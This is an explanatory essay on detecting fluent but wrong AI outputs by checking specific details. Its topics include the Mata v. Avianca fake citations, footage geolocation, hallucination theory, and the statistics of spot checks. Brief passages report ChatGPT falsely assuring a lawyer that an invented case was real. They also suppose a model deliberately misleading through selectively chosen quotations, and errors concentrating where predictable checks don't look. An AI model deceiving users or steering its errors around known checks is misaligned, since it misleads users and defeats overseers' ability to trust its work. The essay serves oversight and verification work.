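# Catching fluent but wrong AI outputs by checking domain-specific details

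## How a detail check works

AI systems write fluent text on almost any subject and make images and video that pass for camera footage, but some of this output is wrong. A *hallucination*, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, usually reads as smoothly as the true statements around it, so a reader without special knowledge has little basis for spotting it. One proposed remedy is the *detail check*. The checker picks one specific claim or feature in the output, such as a case citation, a part number or the line of a ridge, and compares it with an independent record to judge that detail or the whole output. Investigators of war footage worked this way years before ChatGPT's release.

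The court case that made the problem famous was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief arguing that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had done the research with ChatGPT, and the brief relied on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". Judge Castel recorded in his opinion what people found when they looked for that case.

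The checker first picks a specific detail. This citation has several: a case name, volume 925 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter* (the printed decisions of the US appeals courts), page 1339, the Eleventh Circuit, and the year 2019. Each is a *checkable specific*, meaning that a record can show whether it is right or wrong. The argument the citation supports is much harder to check, because that requires someone who knows aviation treaties and bankruptcy law. Next, the checker needs a *reference record*, an independent source to compare the details with. Here, that means the *Federal Reporter* and the court's own files. Finally, the checker compares them. That part of volume 925 contains *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. Mata's lawyers later submitted a copy of "Varghese", but its docket number belongs to a suit against the US Attorney General. The Eleventh Circuit's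 clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

Interpreting a mismatch takes more judgement than finding one. The copy named Patrick Higginbotham, a Fifth Circuit judge, as one of the three judges. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Elrod (2026), pointed out that Higginbotham sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor. His name therefore proves little on its own, whereas the clerk's answer settles the matter.

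Schwartz had run the check himself before the lawyers sent the court their copies. He looked up "Varghese", found nothing, and kept relying on the case. He testified that he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was and that the main legal databases had it. A detail check needs a record independent of the AI being tested, so asking ChatGPT did not count as one.

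Checking one detail also gives evidence about the rest of the document, and a proven fake is stronger evidence than a genuine citation. Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases in the brief, and the few they found did not support the points. Yet Schwartz had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in another database, so a checker who tried only those two would have found nothing wrong. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) ruled on briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, and rejected the idea that genuine citations elsewhere make up for false ones. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court now had to check all of the two lawyers' work, or "independently verify everything Irion and Egli write". Lawyers disagree about whether good past results justify lighter checking. An American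 Bar Association opinion allows it for some specialised legal tools, but a critic in the National Law Review answered that the tools change too fast for past results to serve as a baseline.

A checker can make two kinds of error. A *miss* accepts a wrong output. Schwartz made one, and the ABA Journal reported another in a dispute over a pet dog. A lawyer failed to spot two fake cases in the other side's letter and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. A *false alarm* rejects a correct output, often because a real item is missing from the record or appears there in a different form. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) checked AI-generated references against two scholarly databases and had to keep an "unresolved" group, which mixed fabricated papers with real ones whose entries were incomplete.

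A detail check that misses fewer errors tends to wrongly flag more correct details. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of genuine and false references. On its main public portion, a program that checked only whether each paper's DOI (its permanent identifier) worked as a link caught 22% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. GPT-5.1, with three databases to search, caught 97% of the false references but wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

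### Four levels of check

The easiest check on a source is whether it exists. This *existence check* takes one lookup and no expertise. For example, the fake "Varghese" opinion cites a "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.", but the page it gives contains *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a source exists as logically prior to whether it supports the claim. If some of the links in a text are invented, a test that assumes they all work will overrate the text.

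A citation can describe a real source incorrectly. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, but "Varghese" cites it as an Eleventh Circuit case from 2008. *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts references into exact matches, minor hallucinations, and major hallucinations. An exact match has every field right. A minor hallucination is a real publication with an error such as a wrong author or year, and a major one has no real publication close enough to be what the writer meant. Kim and colleagues rank errors by the effort a human needs to find them. A single lookup exposes a DOI that leads nowhere. Finding real authors attached to an invented title requires some cross-checking between fields, and finding a title that is one or two words off requires even closer checking. They also note that nobody has settled whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference counts as a hallucination,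 and that the answer changes which automated checker ranks first.

A *support check* tests whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for, so someone has to open the source. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats this as the same task as testing any claim against a document. Checking a quotation is quick, because the quoted sentence is either in the text or not. "Varghese", for example, quotes a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, for words that the decision does not contain. Judging whether a decision supports a legal point is slower and requires some legal knowledge. In *Fletcher*, Elrod listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. One of the misstatements was that a decision had reversed sanctions, when it had affirmed them. LawNext reported that the *Whiting* lawyers cited a Supreme Court case on false speech for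 the opposite of what it held.

An existence check misses all of these errors. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes this form, with false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that entirely fake cases are easier to recognise. If that is right, the easiest check is becoming less useful in law.

Checking whether the output has left out anything important takes the most work, because an omission leaves no detail on the page to check. Castel cited an older case in which a lawyer's argument rested on a single decision and the lawyer did not disclose that an appeal court had vacated it. Such a decision can exist, be cited correctly and say what the brief claims, and still be worthless as authority. Legal databases list what later happened to a decision, so a careful checker can find this kind of omission. Few other fields keep a comparable record, so elsewhere the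 checker usually has to know the subject to notice what is missing.

### The same steps with footage

Analysts in *OSINT* (open-source intelligence, or investigation using publicly available material) check images in much the same way. In *geolocation*, they work out where an image was taken by matching visible features, such as a minaret, a bend in a road or a skyline, to maps and other imagery. The reference record is often a satellite photograph. *Building expertise through UGC verification* recounts how one investigator took this up in 2011, during the Libyan civil war. Reports about which towns had fallen contradicted each other, and a video showed a tank driving through what was supposedly the centre of Tiji, one of those towns. The layout of the streets might settle where the tank was, which more press reports would not have done.

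Dating an image, or *chronolocation*, relies on shadows, weather, construction and vegetation. EBU Spotlight's *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* makes geolocation a prerequisite. Shadows require it because the sun's height and direction at a given hour depend on where the camera stands. Once analysts know the place, they can compare the shadows with the sun's known path and the sky with weather reports. A known time can also help find the place. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published an example using SunCalc, a tool that plots the sun's position. When a video carries a time and shows the sun, the analyst can work out which way the camera was pointing, which rules out many candidate places.

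For weapons and vehicles, the details to check are shapes and markings, such as a missile's fins, the number of road wheels on a tank or a serial number on a fragment. The checker compares them with an equipment manual or a photograph of a known example. A match can identify the type of weapon but not who fired it, since several armies may own the same model.

The choice of detail matters as much as the comparison. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS describe a test in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. They took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned in July 2025, used AI to make the building look intact, and added a timestamp of 15 October 2025. The intact walls showed that the image was fake, but the response from Google's Gemini model focused on the shadows and street activity, which it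 described as fitting the time of day on the stamp. Gemini mentioned the fire only after the testers asked whether the picture showed the building as it currently looked.

### Authenticity and accuracy

Someone checking footage also has to establish its *authenticity*, meaning that a camera really recorded the scene and nobody altered it afterwards. This is mostly unnecessary with AI-written text. The reader of a chatbot's answer already knows where it came from and only needs to check its *accuracy*, meaning whether its claims are true. Even when the origin is in doubt, it may not matter much. The *Whiting* lawyers never told the court whether they had used AI, and the court made no finding on it, because the citations were false regardless of where they came from.

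Whether an image or video is authentic is a separate question from whether the claim attached to it is true. An authentic video can carry a false claim, so Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) stresses checking that footage of breaking news is not recycled from an earlier incident. A fake can also depict a real event. Experts disagreed over whether a widely shared clip of an Israeli strike in Tajirish, Iran, was genuine, although nobody disputed the strike itself. The WITNESS staff argue in the Reuters Institute piece that a matched location makes it plausible that an event took place there but does not guarantee that the footage is genuine, since a fake can copy real topography. If the location doesn't match, for example because the ridge behind a town is the wrong shape, the caption is doubtful, but the clip may be either fabricated or a real recording of somewhere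 else.

### The hypothesis, and why overseers care

The reason for checking details in AI output is the hypothesis that models get the general picture right but invent specifics. Willison (2025), a programmer, offers an analogy that would explain this. He calls a language model a "lossy encyclopedia", a huge store of facts compressed in a way that discards information. It can answer broad questions well but fail when the answer depends on exact facts. His example is a request for a starter software project for a specific circuit board and display, and he advises giving the model a correct example to work from.

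*Mata* fits the hypothesis only in part. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. The reply, which cited no cases, said that the answer depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues, and then that bankruptcy does pause the deadline. Castel noted that courts have generally read the Convention as seeking uniform deadlines across countries. The general answer was therefore already doubtful before there was any citation to check. ChatGPT supplied the fake cases when Schwartz asked for cases. Bush quotes an observation from earlier rulings that hallucinations are more likely when little or no real authority fits the request. If that holds widely, invented details would be more common around weak claims, and finding one would be stronger evidence about the whole answer than a random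 slip would be. However, the observation comes from judges and isn't based on measurement.

A detail check works only if errors show up in checkable specifics and checkers notice them. A summary can get every name and date right and still emphasize the wrong points, an error that looking up the details won't reveal. Checkers can also miss errors that a lookup would reveal. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the *Mata* brief, had not opened any of the cases in it. He had read it for flow and large grammatical errors, and fluent text easily passes that kind of reading.

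AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully judge unaided. A detail check suits this purpose because the checker can know far less than the model about the whole and still know, or be able to look up, a part. Schwartz had always practised in state courts and was out of his depth in federal bankruptcy law, but he could have looked up a citation in a database. The overseer also needs some reason to think that the part is informative about the whole.

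Developers could also make the parts easier to check. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that a model answer with an exact quotation from a primary source, name its writer, and let the reader open the surrounding document at once. A fast, cheap model would confirm that the quotation is word for word. One commenter objected that this works only where somebody has already written the fact down explicitly, and that explanation, synthesis and original reasoning have no such passage to quote. The proposal's author conceded that those are most of what people want from these models, and suggested that the model write its synthesis, check it against the sources and label its inferences. A person would still have to judge the inferences. The author also expects that models may one day mislead on purpose, and a model could do that with exact quotations by choosing them selectively.

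## What theory predicts about errors and spot checks

Mathematical arguments support, with qualifications, the claim that a model's errors should cluster in small specifics. They also show that a checker who looks up a few of these specifics learns much more about the whole text from finding an error than from finding none.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection (*pretraining*), then adjust it to be more useful and accurate (*post-training*). Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a pretrained model should be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their answer covers *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes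 572 less than 120,523.

The key quantity is the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once, called the monofact rate or singleton rate. It comes from an old statistical tool, the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list. The chance that the next bird is a new species is then about 20%. To see why, imagine picking a bird at random from the list and looking for its species among the other 99. The species will be missing only if the bird is one of those 20, which happens 20% of the time. The next bird sighted is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 100 birds instead of 99. In the same way, the monofact rate estimates how much of the next batch of text would be new to the model.

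The argument also relies on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated. If a model gave too little probability to some large group of statements, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

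Now suppose that 20% of the facts of some type are one-offs. About 20% of further text of that type would state facts the model has never met, so a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never met. Nothing in the training text separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

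hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude algorithm that memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the monofact rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

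The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training documents state only true facts, that falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Assuming error-free training text favors the model, since errors in that text would normally add to its own. The one-fact assumption could matter more, and Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make hallucination rarer than their bound allows. They also prove a version that relaxes the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of these bounds, dropping part of that assumption makes the error term grow with the size of the training set, so the bound guarantees nothing when the set is large enough.

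Birthdays are a good test of the third assumption. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the simple bound is useless unless nearly every birthday appears only once in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version for questions with a single right answer that also lets the model reply "I don't know". This version reduces the term for birthdays to 2/364, about half a point. In their main example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure is approximate, because the theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, which is about 12 points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. The strict guarantee is therefore around 8% for a million examples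 and 19% for a billion, less any miscalibration.

Kalai and colleagues base their proof on an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that a model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements, apart from small correction terms. When a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can judge statements about it no better than a coin toss. It misjudges half the time, and doubling that rate means that nearly all its answers are wrong. The formal proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), treats the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, since the training data contain no information about it, so training cannot improve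 the model's guess.

The result uses the facts a model saw only once to estimate how many other facts it never saw, and the guaranteed errors are among those unseen facts. A model may well have memorised a fact it saw once, so the result doesn't imply that it gets such facts wrong. The percentage weights questions by how often they come up in text. Einstein's birthday comes up often and models seldom get it wrong, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a far higher error rate than the overall figure.

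Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple word-pair models, which are small enough to control fully. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It stopped there because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. They then deliberately repeated as little as 5% of the training data, which made the models overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by up to 40%. Fine-tuned language models showed the same pattern on written biographies. Developers normally remove duplicates from training text, and these results suggest that doing so can increase hallucination.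 The results can't be used to estimate the rate for any commercial model, because the slope changed with the type of model and the data.

The fourth assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, is the least realistic. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If half of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes one discovery there for every hallucination. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and the models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once made more correct proposals that they could not have seen before. The gap in the data that leads to hallucinations therefore also leads to correct guesses.

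The best details to check are those that nobody could infer from the rest of the text. Given only that an engineer was born in Osaka, a model can infer that the engineer is Japanese and will usually be right, so a correct nationality is weak evidence that the model had any other information about this person. A correct patent number is strong evidence because the model couldn't have inferred it.

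Invented citations are the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala conclude that models have no statistical need to produce them. Authors want readers, so a published article usually turns up in many places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the cause, since a network has to store article titles along with everything else. Court decisions probably vary more in how often people mention them. A landmark ruling comes up often, like a national capital, while a trial judge's routine order may come up as rarely as an obituary. A question can also have no true answer, as when ChatGPT's user in *Mata* asked for cases supporting a doubtful argument. Kalai and Vempala mention such prompts as a separate cause of hallucination, outside their bound, which fits the judges' observation that fake cases appear where there is little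 real authority.

The theory also implies that if a fact is rare in the training text because few people wrote it down, the checker will have trouble finding it too. Facts that appear all over the web are the easiest to look up, but they need the least checking. Detail checks work best when a specialised register, such as a court docket or a parts catalogue, holds facts that few web pages repeat.

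### Grading, abstention and search

Falsehoods are still avoidable in a finished product. The bound on errors subtracts miscalibration, so a miscalibrated model can avoid it, and post-training makes models less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never errs because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

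"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores higher, on average, by guessing a date, even with only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model will tend to pick one that guesses.

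They propose stating a penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points (9 points at t = 0.9), and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with one point off for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated a penalty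 of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. The models adjusted to the stated penalty, but too little. A precise date or page number in their answers was therefore poor evidence that the model had good grounds for it.

Training can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Better knowledge can replace abstention only up to a point. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer, but a model can always decline to answer.

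Search access changes the problem more than abstention does. The bound concerns facts that a model must produce from its training, and a model that can open the right document no longer has to guess. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a text in front of it, since comparing the output with the text would expose the mistake. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, in practice, the search may still find nothing relevant or the model may misread what it finds. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model must again rely on its training, and right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. When the model misreads a source, it cites a real document for a claim the document doesn't support, so wider use of search should make it more important to check that sources support the claims attached to them.

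Both changes also make errors rarer in the text that reaches the reader. That is an improvement, but it makes the remaining errors harder to find by sampling.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a report contains 40 checkable specifics, 2 of them wrong, and a checker picks 10 at random. The easiest way to get the chance of finding an error is to work out the chance of missing both. The first wrong detail is among the 30 unchecked ones with probability 30/40. If it is, 29 unchecked places remain among the other 39, so the second is also unchecked with probability 29/39. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

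1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44%

A checker who looks up a quarter of the details is more likely than not to find no errors.

| Wrong details among 40 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 5 | 51% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% | over 99% |

A small sample will usually expose a text full of errors but can easily miss one or two. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two wrong details, the checker would have to look up 31 of the 40, which is too many for a spot check. These figures also assume that the checker recognises every error they look up. If a lookup exposes a wrong detail only 80% of the time, the 44% chance falls to about 36%.

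When every detail in a random sample passes, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of all details is wrong, n random checks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Thirty clean checks are therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below about 10%, and 300 that it is below about 1%. For ten checks, the rule gives a limit of 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. The rule suits a long text or a stream of outputs, where the sample is a small part of the total. In the 40-detail report, ten checks cover a quarter of the details, so the limit is a little tighter, but even with nine details wrong, all ten checks would pass about 5% of the time.

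A limit on the error rate may still be far from what the reader needs, because the acceptable rate depends on how the output will be used. A 1% error rate is excellent for background facts in a history essay, but it means two wrong doses in a list of 200 drug doses.

### What a failure and a pass are worth

People often check details to judge the whole output, which requires Bayes' rule. In an example with made-up but plausible numbers, 200 of 1,000 outputs are unsound, meaning that a reader would go wrong by relying on them. A randomly chosen detail fails its check in 30% of unsound outputs and in 2% of sound ones, since sound work contains slips too.

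The check then fails for 60 of the 200 unsound outputs and 16 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 76 outputs that fail, 60 are unsound, so one failure raises the probability that an output is unsound from 20% to about 79%. The other 924 outputs pass, and 140 of them are unsound, so one pass lowers the probability only to about 15%.

The difference arises because a failure changes the odds much more than a pass does. A failure is 15 times as likely in an unsound output as in a sound one (30% against 2%), so it multiplies the odds of unsoundness by 15. A pass is only somewhat less likely in an unsound output (70% against 98%), so it multiplies those odds by about 0.71. It takes about eight passes to cancel one failure. This supports a judge's instinct to stop trusting a brief after finding one invented case.

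The asymmetry depends on these numbers and can reverse, making a pass more informative than a failure. GPT-5.1, for instance, wrongly flagged so many genuine references in the HALLMARK test that a flag from it only doubles the odds that a reference is false, while a pass divides them by about 17. Before treating a failed check as strong evidence of an error, a reviewer should find out how often correct details fail it.

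### Checks that overlap

Details in one text tend to be right or wrong together, so ten passed checks are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. If the checks were independent, ten passes in a row would lower the probability of unsoundness in the example above from 20% to less than 1%.

In the extreme case, the failure rates are the same but an output's details either all pass or all fail. The first check still fails in 30% of unsound outputs, but if it passes, the other nine will too. Ten passes therefore leave the probability that the output is unsound at 15%, the same as after one pass. Real texts fall somewhere between 15% and 1%, and the number of checks alone is not enough to tell where. Checking ten dates copied from one encyclopedia article is closer to making one check than ten. A checker can get more from the same effort by choosing details that would have come from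 different sources or would go wrong for different reasons.

This objection doesn't affect the sampling table. The checker picks details at random, so the probabilities are the same whether the wrong details are scattered or bunched. Bunching does matter if the checker picks a block of text instead. Suppose the 40 details fill four pages, ten to a page, and the checker verifies one page chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two errors is 25% if they are on the same page and 50% if they are on different pages.

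The theory of one-off facts implies a difficulty with spot checks that is specific to models. A spot check of a human author works partly because care is a habit, so someone who verified one date probably verified the next. A model's accuracy depends heavily on how often each fact appeared in its training data. It may get every famous date right and invent the obscure ones, so a correct famous date is weak evidence that the obscure ones are correct. The checker should therefore judge the accuracy of rare details by checking a sample of them.

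### Checks that the author can predict

An author who knows which ten of the forty details the checker will look up can get those right and be careless, or dishonest, about the other thirty. The chance of finding at least one of the two errors then falls from 44% to zero. A pass becomes uninformative because sound and unsound outputs pass equally often. A failure would still be strong evidence that the output is unsound, but failures would be very rare.

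Errors can end up concentrated where reviewers don't look, even if the author doesn't intend it. If a law firm's reviewers check only whether cited cases exist, the errors that reach the court will be misquotations and misreadings of real cases. A developer who trains a model against an automated factuality score risks the same result, because training will improve whatever the score covers and may leave other errors in place.

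Choosing the checks at random, after the text is final, restores the 44%. The author may know that ten checks are coming but can't know where, so the only safe course is to get everything right. Tax authorities announce that they audit but keep the selection secret for the same reason.

Choosing details at random ignores what the checker knows. Suppose 10 of the 40 details are obscure, and the checker suspects from the theory above that errors gather there. If both errors are among those 10, checking all 10 is certain to find them. If both are elsewhere, it finds nothing. Checking five random details from the obscure group and five from the rest gives a 78% chance of finding an error in the first case and 31% in the second. This split seems a sensible default for a checker who isn't sure where the errors are, and the author can't predict which details the checker will pick.

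An overseer who wants to estimate an error rate needs random checks, not targeted ones. If a checker picks the five most suspicious citations in a brief and three are fake, it doesn't follow that 60% of the citations are fake. The rule of three doesn't apply to targeted samples either. Finding no errors in the most suspicious details is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the checker's skill at spotting suspicious details, which no formula can measure. Targeted checks are more useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular brief. A lawyer making that decision should start with the case its argument depends on most, which a random sample may well miss.

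### From sound details to a sound whole

Everything so far assumes that unsound outputs fail detail checks more often than sound ones, but some kinds of unsound output don't. The writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand found this problem with what she calls *epistemic spot checks*. Before trusting a nonfiction book, she samples its claims, often from the early chapters, and investigates whether they are true.

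Two of the books were about the fall of the western Roman empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both passed almost flawlessly, but they blame different causes. Harper gives climate and disease a central role and uses the word "plague" 651 times. Ward-Perkins uses it six times, mostly to dismiss it as a cause, and devotes much of his book to pottery. Each author gives the other's explanation almost no attention. The books may both be partly right, since the empire could have declined for several reasons, but they can't both be right about which cause mattered most.

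By Bayes' rule, the checks were good evidence about whether these historians handle facts carefully, but almost no evidence about whether their explanations are right. A historian with a mistaken theory of Rome's fall will date an emperor's capture correctly about as often as one with the right theory. If passing is equally likely either way, even a hundred passes would leave the odds that a theory is right unchanged. The evidence each author left out could distinguish the theories, but no sample of the book's claims can include it.

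She also found that a quick lookup can confirm a false claim. One book stated that nobody built ships bigger than the Romans' until the 15th century. When she and three other people searched for the claim, the results appeared to confirm it. She caught the mistake only because she knew enough about medieval China to wonder about Chinese ships, which had exceeded the Roman size about a century before European ships did. A web search may not be an independent check, because if the web repeats an error, the model may have learned it there and the checker will find it there too. Repetition makes errors copied from training text worse. Kalai and colleagues count these errors as a separate cause of hallucination that doesn't involve one-off facts.

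Broad claims were even harder to check. She looked into another history's claim that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe, and found that scholars disagreed even on whether British patent protection was strong or weak. No reference record settles that kind of question. Checking one paragraph of a published paper thoroughly took her 10 to 20 hours. She has since put more weight on targeted checks than random ones, working out a book's overall argument and finding the facts it depends on.

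Her experience shows that sound details can accompany a wrong conclusion even in careful work, but it covers only a handful of books by human authors, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Proofs that a few random checks can settle

In one setting, a few random checks are enough. Computer scientists proved in 1992 that anyone with an ordinary formal proof can rewrite it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The checker reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time. Ten independent rounds cut the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a thousand.

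A suitable encoding spreads every error across nearly the whole text. If we turn each of the 40 details into a number, exactly one polynomial of degree 39 or less passes through all 40 numbers. The encoding lists that polynomial's values at 4,001 points instead of 40, using clock-style arithmetic that wraps round at 4,001. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at 39 points at most, so if someone changes a single detail and encodes the new list, at least 3,962 of the 4,001 values change. One random comparison with the correct encoding then has a 99% chance of exposing the false detail, compared with 2.5% for one random check of the plain list.

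A full probabilistically checkable proof can be checked without a correct copy to compare it with. The checker tests whether the few values it reads are consistent with one another and with the rules of the statement. Extra tests catch a cheat who fills the table with numbers that don't come from any polynomial.

Ordinary prose has no such encoding. Changing one date in a biography leaves every other sentence as it was, so a checker finds the error only by checking that date. Prose also lacks exact rules that would let a checker recognise a false conclusion from a few fragments, since nobody has expressed claims like "plague brought down Rome" as equations. Even a perfect formal proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so a claim about somebody's birthday still needs a record from outside the text. Checkers can, however, easily borrow one feature of these proofs by making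 the author commit to the full text before anyone chooses what to check.

Camera footage is somewhat closer to the encoded proof, because a single physical scene produces all of its details. If a caption misstates a video's time by three hours, every shadow should point in the wrong direction for the stated time, so one false caption can conflict with the footage in many places. But a forger can still alter one part of a picture and leave the rest consistent, as in the Kut photograph.

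## Measurements of where models get facts wrong

If the theory of one-off facts is right, models should mostly get names, dates and numbers wrong, and make more errors on rarer facts. Controlled tests largely support this, but most of them cover only names, dates and numbers, so they could hardly have found errors elsewhere. A study of real conversations found more mixed results.

### What wrong answers look like

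*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, with questions based on 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The questions, such as "When was Albert Einstein born?", were split equally among dates, relationships, measurements and places, and the models answered without search. In English, GPT-4o got 34% of the dates and 32% of the relationships wrong, compared with about 17% of the measurements and 13% of the places. It almost never declined to answer. In languages with little text to train on, its overall error rate was 44%, about twice the English rate.

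Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. In 34%, the model confused people or things with similar names. In 28%, it substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and in 24% it gave a wrong number with the right unit. The remaining 14% included inventions with no obvious origin. Checking only that a person or date exists would do little to catch most of these errors, because the other person and the date of death are both real. The checker has to look up the exact fact in question. The proportions partly reflect the choice of questions, since a test with more questions about dates would produce more wrong dates.

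Human writers also make many of their provable mistakes in names and numbers. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, and 200 of them fixed a wrong word or number. That share probably overstates how often human errors involve specific details, because newspapers correct what someone can prove wrong and seldom correct misplaced emphasis. AI benchmarks have a similar bias because their designers need questions with provable answers.

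Iwamoto and colleagues found a difference between human and AI mistakes. About a fifth of Nikkei's corrections fixed slips such as a wrong character that sounds like the right one, "2 tons" for 20,000 tons, or a price per barrel that should have been per gallon. Among 620 wrong AI answers from two older test sets, only one was of this type, although one of the sets contained errors that its makers had deliberately induced. The AI's wrong numbers usually had the right number of digits, and its wrong names were of the right kind, such as one former prime minister in place of another. An editor may notice an absurd tonnage without looking anything up, but a wrong figure of a sensible size doesn't stand out in this way.

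*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) located errors within answers. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a small model built for Arabic, answered 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, and experts marked every wrong stretch of text. One question asked which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly named al-Hajj and verse 18, but gave the second verse as 29 when it is 77. The experts marked only the "29". 45% of the answers contained an error, and the 2,419 marked stretches had a median length of six words.

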